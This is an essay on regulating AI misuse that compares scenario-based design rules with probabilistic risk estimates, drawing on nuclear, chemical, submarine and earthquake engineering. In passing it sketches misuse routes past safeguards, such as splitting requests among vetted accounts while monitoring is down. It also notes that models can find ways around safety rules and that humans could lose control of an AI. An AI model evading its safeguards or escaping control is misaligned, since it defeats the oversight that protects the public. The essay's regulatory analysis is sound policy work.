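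A defender of scenarios can reply that these were badly written. The American chemical rule prescribes the length of the release, the wind and the weather, which leaves analysts less room to differ. But a regulator could prescribe the inputs to a risk calculation too. Agreement seems to come from fixing the inputs, whether or not one of them is a probability, but analysts who all use the same wrong input will agree on a wrong answer. Fixing the inputs also doesn't remove all disagreement. In a comparison of computer models with measured ammonia releases, HSE (2022) reported that predictions from one group of models varied by a factor of 10 to 100.

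For AI, the scenario "a novice obtains serious help" would be as ambiguous as "catastrophic rupture". Stating the attackers' number, budget and accounts should make testers' results more consistent, although a more skilled red team would still get further.

### Whether anyone can check compliance

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies a submarine only on evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or testing. According to Touzet and colleagues, it does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers must show, for instance, that the hull withstands the pressure at a specified depth. They use probabilities only to improve designs that involve technology with no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

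A scenario-based requirement for AI would have a similar advantage. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, red-teamers could measure how long it took to evade the safeguards, but the developer had to guess how many people would attack and how patient they would be. A design scenario specifies both, so a regulator can repeat the attack and see whether the safeguards pass.

A test that is easy to check may still be weak evidence of safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. Without a history of such decisions, an AI developer could pass a red-teaming exercise just because the testers were unlucky.

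A regulator can partly meet this objection by also checking development decisions, such as whether the developer left hazardous biology out of the training data. A risk estimate would have the same problem, because it would depend on the same red-teaming results and on several guesses that nobody could check.

### Events that nobody listed

Risk analysis has a better record of finding unexpected accidents, and the main evidence comes from nuclear power. Early American rules relied on design basis accidents, such as a broken pipe plus one failed component. Regulators required little protection against worse accidents because they thought layered defences made them too unlikely to matter.

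The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used event trees, which trace how an accident develops as each safety system works or fails, and fault trees, which trace what could make each system fail. These methods let analysts study combinations of failures. A plant with 20 safety components has 20 possible single failures, 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three.

After a combination of faults caused the Three Mile Island accident, regulators took probabilistic analysis more seriously, but they added it to the old rules instead of replacing them. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic analysis in all regulatory matters, as far as the state of the art allowed, to complement deterministic methods. Nourbakhsh, who worked for the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety but gives his own views, writes in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*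 that the resulting changes to reactor rules were voluntary alternatives. A plant still had to withstand the broken pipe, and its analysts also looked for combinations of smaller failures.

Probabilistic analysis also has gaps. Nourbakhsh notes that analysts cannot yet model how a badly run organisation affects safety. After the Fukushima accident, an NRC task force still recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis, despite decades of probabilistic analysis.

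An AI developer could use event trees without trusting any of their probabilities. The trees might show, for example, that a group could succeed by splitting its requests among vetted accounts while monitoring was down. The developer could then add that attack to its design basis. Testing the system with each safeguard removed in turn would help with causes of failure that the event trees had missed.

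### Keeping cost in proportion to danger

Companies spend more where harm is more likely under a risk-based rule, but may spend the same everywhere under a fixed scenario. When the EPA first proposed that chemical companies assume a ten-minute release, a consultancy paper, *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program*, objected that this could severely overestimate some hazards and underestimate others.

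In the ammonia exercise, one team counted how many independent barriers would have to fail before each accident, instead of estimating frequencies. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents and a break at the ship's unloading arm among the least likely. The other six teams all rated the truck's tank the least likely to fail, and four of them rated the ship's arm the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues blamed the barrier-counting method, which took no account of how good each barrier was. A company that followed that team's ranking might have spent its money on the wrong equipment. The other six teams produced similar rankings even though their frequency estimates differed widely, so poor estimates can still help to set priorities.

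Defenders of scenario-based rules can answer that no one can keep cost in proportion to an unknown likelihood. If plausible inputs to a risk estimate can justify almost any requirement, they can also justify almost any budget. A regulator can still scale requirements to how bad an attack could be, though not to how likely it is, by setting more severe scenarios for models that could do more harm, as RAND's security levels allow.

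### How easily a company can bend the result

A company can skew a risk estimate in its favour without saying anything false. If the estimate is the product of four inputs and the company halves each one, perhaps by always choosing the more favourable of two respectable studies, the estimated risk falls by a factor of 16.

The company can also choose its analysts. In the ammonia exercise, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected by a once-in-100,000-years accident ranged from 20 to 2,000, even though no real plant's future depended on the answer. All exceeded the Dutch limit of ten because the organisers had invented a dense population around the site. Whether a real plant closer to the limit passed might depend on which team assessed it.

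The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, has published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. The essay describes how oil companies sort risks into broad categories, the worst of which can require a plant to shut down. The author says companies try every option to avoid a shutdown, "often including motivated reasoning".

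Companies can also get a scenario weakened, as the industry's objections to the NRC's attacker profile in 2003 suggest. A single scenario for a whole industry may attract more lobbying, because one concession reduces every company's costs. But outsiders can easily understand what it means to remove a weapon from the profile or cut the attackers' budget, while they would need much more expertise to notice that an input to a risk calculation had fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. Scenarios lose this advantage if each company writes its own or keeps it secret.

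### Whether "credible" hides a probability

The most serious objection to scenario-based rules is that they rely on probabilities while claiming to do without them. Someone has to decide which scenarios are credible. The engineer writing for MIRI says that the oil industry treats an exploding reactor as credible and a meteor strike as not. The reason is surely that the explosion is more likely. Nourbakhsh accepts that nuclear regulators used "implied, but un-quantified" elements of probability to choose design basis accidents, and says that people have interpreted "credible" to mean more often than once in a million years.

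Defenders can accept the point and argue that a coarse judgment, made once and in public, may be safer than a precise figure nobody can check. In a hypothetical example, experts' estimates of how often an attack would succeed without safeguards range from once in 100 years to once in 10,000 years, on average. If "credible" means more often than once in a million years, this disagreement doesn't matter, because all the experts consider the attack credible. If the regulator instead tolerates one success in 10,000 years, the requirement depends on which estimate it uses. Safeguards would have to prevent 99 per cent of successes under the first estimate, while none would be required under the second.

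This reply works only if nearly everyone's estimate falls on the same side of the cut-off. It also does not help the regulator choose which credible threat a scenario-based rule should cover. Specialists may consider both a group of four amateurs and an organisation of 30 professionals credible, and the choice between them depends on how much protection society wants and who else can deal with the stronger group. A coarse judgment can also go unexamined for years, as happened with the assumption that severe reactor accidents were too improbable to plan for. The regulator should therefore publish its reasons and a date for reviewing them.

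In earthquake engineering, Julian Bommer argued in 2002 that people had exaggerated the division between deterministic and probabilistic methods, and that insisting on it made it harder to choose the best method for each project. Engineers using a deterministic method start with a particular earthquake, but they still have to choose how strong they assume the shaking will be. If they choose the 84th percentile, they accept that about one such earthquake in six would shake the site harder. Engineers using a probabilistic method start with many earthquakes, and can pick out the one that contributes most to the danger. Bommer thought the right mixture depended on the project, the region and the available data.

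*Seismic Hazard with Deterministic Maximum Limits* (Bradley, 2025) explains why a 2024 draft specification for New Zealand drops the deterministic limit on shaking in the country's 2004 standard, while the American standard keeps its limit.

Bommer's argument applies only partly to AI misuse. Earthquake engineers have records from which they can at least roughly estimate the probability that a scenario implies. AI developers have no comparable record of attempted attacks, so the two approaches differ more for AI than for earthquakes.

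### What critics of AI safety frameworks want

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to use both risk-based and scenario-based rules, as all five industries they studied do, though the balance varies. Banks rely mainly on probabilities but must also survive simulated recessions chosen by regulators. Aircraft manufacturers estimate the likelihood of many hazards but must also show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is.

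Touzet and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that AI developers can yet offer strong deterministic guarantees. A general-purpose model can behave in so many ways that nobody can draw up a complete and stable list of accidents. Models can find ways around safety rules. And nobody can directly test some catastrophes, such as humans losing control of an AI. Touzet and colleagues think the probability of the worst harms must be zero, and call for urgent research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

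Their doubts about testing matter less for misuse, since red-teamers can carry out a specified attack on the safeguards without causing the disaster. They also demand zero probability, which the industries they studied do not achieve. SUBSAFE aims for "maximum reasonable assurance", and an aircraft that can climb on one engine may still crash if it loses two.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, another essay that MIRI published but that represents only its authors' views, argues against relying on a list. Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined frameworks that five AI companies published between December 2023 and March 2025 and have mostly revised since. They compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones they can't detect. They found that the frameworks mostly covered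 only the first. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough.

Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has identified, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They think a company that leaves persuasion out should show that the chance of a catastrophe from persuasion is below a stated figure. They accept that the number may be a guess, but want others to be able to see and criticise it.

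Collman and colleagues are right to criticise lists of scenarios. A developer that withstands every attack in its design basis has not shown that it can withstand other attacks, and attackers have good reason to look for those. Estimating the total risk is a weaker remedy. If one company put the risk from unidentified dangers at 2 per cent and another put it at 0.02 per cent, no test could show which was closer. Collman and colleagues also believe that companies face strong pressure to avoid honest assessments, and the same pressure would affect these estimates. Publishing an estimate would still be useful, because a company that admitted to a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe would have to explain why it was continuing. But a regulator should not let a low estimate excuse a company from defending against the listed scenarios.

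Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety assurance, object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards for a different reason, which is that a safety case is meant to change with the system and its setting. After considering which methods from established industries would work for advanced AI, they recommend identifying hazards, setting an acceptable level of risk, and controlling and monitoring the hazards from early design until the system is retired. They criticise AI researchers who borrow the term "safety case" but apply it mainly to the decision to release a model.

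That criticism would be fair of a design scenario that stayed the same for years, but less so of one that the regulator revised after each new model or evasion technique. A regularly revised scenario could also serve as one piece of evidence in a broader safety case. Some rigidity is useful, though, because a company that can change both its argument and the standard it has to meet can always produce a document that supports release. Feakins and colleagues themselves warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision.

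### Ways to combine the approaches

Engineers have combined the two approaches in several ways, and each depends on something that an AI regulator may not have.

| Combination | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios set a minimum, and risk analysis looks for gaps | Nuclear reactors | A duty to revise the scenarios when analysts find a gap |
| Scenarios set a minimum, and costs and benefits decide what to add | Nuclear reactors | Rough estimates of benefit, and a minimum that companies cannot trade away |
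| A probability determines how severe the scenario is | The proposed new definition of maximum rainfall | A usable estimate of how often events of each size occur |
| A scenario limits what a risk calculation can demand | Buildings near active faults in the United States | An agreed scenario, a floor and an estimate of the remaining risk |
| Each approach governs different dangers | Nourbakhsh's proposal for defence in depth | A rule for deciding which danger belongs where |

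Looking for gaps seems easiest to apply to AI misuse, because analysts can find a dangerous combination of failures without knowing how likely it is. The rules must then require the developer to act on what the analysts find. Otherwise the developer could keep passing the old test while its own analysts knew of a better attack.

Using costs and benefits to decide on safeguards beyond the minimum also looks practical. The NRC must ignore cost when it sets the minimum, but it can consider cost when it decides whether to require more. An AI regulator could similarly require every dangerous model to withstand a specified group of attackers, then use break-even analysis to decide whether to require additional safeguards, such as stricter identity checks. Errors in a rough estimate would do less damage here because they would affect only the additional safeguards.

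Using a probability to choose the severity of the attack is much harder. Specialists have too little evidence to identify the biological attack that someone would attempt once in 10,000 years. They might be able to do this for common cybercrime, but they would still have to rely on judgment for the largest attacks. Using a scenario as a cap, as earthquake engineers do, is easier, but companies would have an incentive to argue that the scenario should assume a weak attacker.

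Nourbakhsh suggests relying on quantitative risk assessment when uncertainty and stakes are both low, and on layers of protection when the facts are uncertain and the stakes are high. An AI regulator could follow this by setting a tolerable level of loss for ordinary fraud and a design scenario for biological attacks. The regulator would have to decide which dangers belong in which group, because a company could otherwise pick whichever rule was cheaper to meet.
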